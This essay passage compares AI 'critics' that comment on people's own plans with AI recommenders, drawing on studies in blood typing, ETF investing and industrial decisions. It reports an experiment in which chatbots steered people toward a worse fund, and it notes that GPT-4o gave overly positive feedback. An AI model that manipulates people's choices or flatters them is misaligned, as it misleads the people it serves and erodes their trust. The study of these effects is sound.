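A critic needs less knowledge than a system that solves the whole problem. Software with data only on how much fuel an aircraft burns with its gear down could have warned the crew of flight 3378 that they wouldn't reach Vienna, even if it couldn't identify the best alternative airport. DRDC Valcartier therefore considers critics suitable for open-ended tasks in which nobody can give the software complete knowledge, or in which users want to make the decision themselves.

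In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) tested a critic in blood typing. Medical technologists had to identify antibodies in a patient's blood, which matters because some antibodies attack donated red cells. One group worked with the critic and the other had no decision support.

Across four cases, technologists with the critic had a significantly lower rate of misdiagnosis (p < 0.000005). The p-value doesn't measure how many misdiagnoses the critic prevented. The comparison was with no support, so it doesn't show whether a program that proposed the antibodies itself would have done better or worse.

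Critics can make mistakes. If one objects to a correct answer, the person has to judge the objection, which takes some of the same effort as judging a recommendation, but they at least start with an answer and the reasons for it. A critic can also comment on a partial answer. For example, if a technologist rules out an antibody too early, the critic can point out the error before they base the rest of the diagnosis on it.

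### Two assistants for the same investor

Language models can criticise plans that people describe in ordinary words. Reicherts and colleagues compared such a critic with a recommender in their study of exchange-traded funds. The 21 participants, 18 of whom had invested in such funds, had to build a portfolio for a cautious 40-year-old who would hold it for about ten years. They could choose from 31 funds on a simulated trading platform.

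Each participant made three rounds of trades, set in 2024, 2026 and 2028. In each round, they received $10,000 to invest and a news article about the economy. The first round had no AI. In the other two, they used one assistant and then the other, in random order.

Both assistants used the language model GPT-4o. The critic asked for a written plan and returned it with comments in bold, such as a note that two planned purchases covered much the same market. The researchers instructed the critic not to recommend particular funds, though it sometimes mentioned one as a possible alternative. Participants could consult each assistant only once.

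| | Recommender | Comments on own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for the round | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Average number of funds viewed in detail | 12.9 | 19.7 |
| Average number of trades | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Average increase in countries held | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Found the assistant helpful | 71% | 81% |
| Said it gave them new insights | 67% | 52% |
| Confident before seeing the result | 86% | 67% |
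| Satisfied after seeing the result | 43% | 67% |

With comments, participants also spread their money more evenly across countries. The recommender did slightly better at spreading it across sectors.

These small differences are weak evidence that comments improve decisions. The researchers reported no significance tests, and results varied far more between participants than between the assistants. The standard deviation of the increase in countries was 5.9 with comments and 4.2 with recommendations, while the averages differed by 0.7. Participants also spent twice as long on the round with comments, which may explain part of any benefit.

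Participants felt surer of their decisions with the recommender, but fewer were happy with the outcome. Reicherts and colleagues suggest that participants may have relied on it too much, and that they felt less responsible for recommended trades and blamed the assistant when these went badly. But satisfaction depended partly on fund prices that the researchers had invented, so it is a poor measure of how good the decisions were.

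Some of the eleven participants who preferred the recommender found it easier to act on. One participant wished the critic were "less stuck in my way of doing things". Some participants found its comments too general to use because it pointed out problems with a plan without suggesting what to do instead.

### Effort and timing

Participants spent an average of 8.4 minutes writing their plans, which accounts for most of the extra time. Some found this annoying, and others struggled to explain why they wanted a fund at all. A few thought that writing had stopped them from investing on a vague feeling.

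Evaluating a recommendation takes effort too. One participant wanted to check every point the recommender made, whereas the comments needed only a "small check". On average, however, participants began trading about 20 seconds sooner after receiving comments than after receiving recommendations, which is far less than the eight minutes spent writing.

A designer could reduce the amount of writing required. Participants suggested letting users enter trial trades on the platform and add one line of reasoning to each. A crew could tap Hanover and Berlin on the map and choose "short flight" or "good connections" as a reason. Zhang and Reicherts describe an earlier chatbot that asked experienced stock investors questions about their plans. It got them to reconsider things they had neglected, but it followed fixed rules, so some questions had little to do with what the investors were thinking.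 A language model could adapt its questions to the answers.

Criticism can also come too late. Participants who already had a detailed plan gained little from the comments. Some of these plans needed little improvement, but one participant admitted that someone who believes in a plan will treat criticism of it as noise. Others looked for sentences that confirmed their strategy, and one warned that this would make him overconfident.

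Recommendations, by contrast, tend to come too early. Zhang and Reicherts suggest that support works best when someone has a rough idea but is still weighing its pros and cons. For a crew, that might be when it has narrowed the choice to Hanover and Berlin. A question about traffic would then affect the choice without requiring the crew to abandon a decision it had already announced to the passengers.

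### A general-purpose assistant and a grave decision

A chatbot can use any of these forms of support, but it rarely has information in advance about who is asking or what they already know. Suppose a woman asks whether her 82-year-old father should have heart surgery. The chatbot could recommend for or against it, and she might accept the recommendation because it sounds informed. The research on specialised aids suggests starting instead with the steps that come before the decision.

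First, the assistant could ask what she and her father are inclined to do, and why. She might reply that he fears spending his last months in hospital more than he fears dying. That fear may matter more than anything in his medical record, and the assistant could not have inferred it from his age and diagnosis. If she has no opinion yet, asking what worries her most would be a better start than demanding a plan.

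Next, it could set out the evidence for and against surgery, with sources she can open and discuss with the surgeon. A table may be better for this than a long conversation. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave 134 industrial decision makers either a chatbot or a dashboard with charts and tables. The chatbot made the work feel less demanding and sped up the easier tasks, but these advantages shrank as the tasks became more complex. Neither tool consistently led to more accurate decisions. Figliè and colleagues recommend combining conversation with displays that people can inspect.

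Finally, the assistant could list what it did not consider. It hasn't seen the father's scans, it can't examine him, and it may not know how often this hospital performs the operation. These details are more useful than a general warning that AI can make mistakes, because each one gives the daughter a question to ask the surgeon. The list will be incomplete, because the assistant can't recognise every gap in what it knows.

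If the assistant asks for her view first, it may simply agree with her. Some participants in the investment study found the comments too positive. Reicherts and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's general behaviour and suggest instructing the model to be more critical. An assistant could also present the strongest evidence against her view before any evidence that supports it.

A conversation can steer people as strongly as a recommendation. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. The effect was no weaker when participants were told that the chatbot came from a bank with a disclosed interest.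 Human advisers paid to promote a fund had less influence than the chatbots.

These chatbots were trying to persuade, so the experiment is weak evidence about an assistant that presents both sides fairly. But it does show that dialogue alone doesn't protect people from a bad answer. If the assistant leans towards surgery, it would be better to say so than to ask a series of questions that all point in that direction.

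Koon wants people to be able to direct where, when and how an AI contributes to their reasoning. That includes asking for a recommendation. If the daughter has read the evidence, talked to her father and still wants to know what the assistant would choose, refusing to answer would also take control away from her. At that point, she can use a recommendation to test her view rather than replace it.

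### When a plain recommendation is better

The strongest objection to this approach is that it may waste a very capable system. If an AI makes better decisions than the people it helps, giving them only evidence and questions lets them reach a worse answer.

Suppose an AI would choose a suitable airport in 95 of 100 diversions, and crews with process-oriented support would do so in 88. Crews that always accepted the AI's recommendation would make five errors instead of 12. Process-oriented support would lead to less harm overall only if an AI error were more than 2.4 times as harmful as a crew error. If hints and a well-designed table raised the crews to 94, that threshold would fall to 1.2. Choosing between the two approaches therefore requires measuring how well people do with good support, rather than only comparing the AI with unaided people.

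Process-oriented support can also use more of a capable system's abilities than the objection assumes. In the study by Wu and colleagues, the physicians' plans and the model's recommendations complemented each other, so an assistant could read a physician's plan and list important tests or treatments missing from it. For this to help, physicians would still have to accept the good suggestions.

There are several situations in which a plain recommendation is preferable:

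- **The answer is easy to check.** If only one airport in range is open, the aid should name it and show that the others are closed.
- **There is no time to deliberate, and the system measures what matters.** Collision-avoidance commands are the clearest case.
- **The AI is reliably better at the actual decision.** Tests have to include the information that people would have on the spot, and the harm done by each kind of error.
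- **The person already has an answer.** A second opinion can then confirm it or give them a reason to look again.
- **A mistake costs little and is easy to reverse.** Few people want to write a rationale before choosing a restaurant.

Severity alone doesn't determine whether an AI should recommend a decision or support the steps before it. If someone tells a chatbot about crushing chest pain and asks whether to wait until morning, the chatbot should tell them to call an ambulance immediately. Asking what they think first would waste time, and an unnecessary call does far less harm than a missed heart attack.
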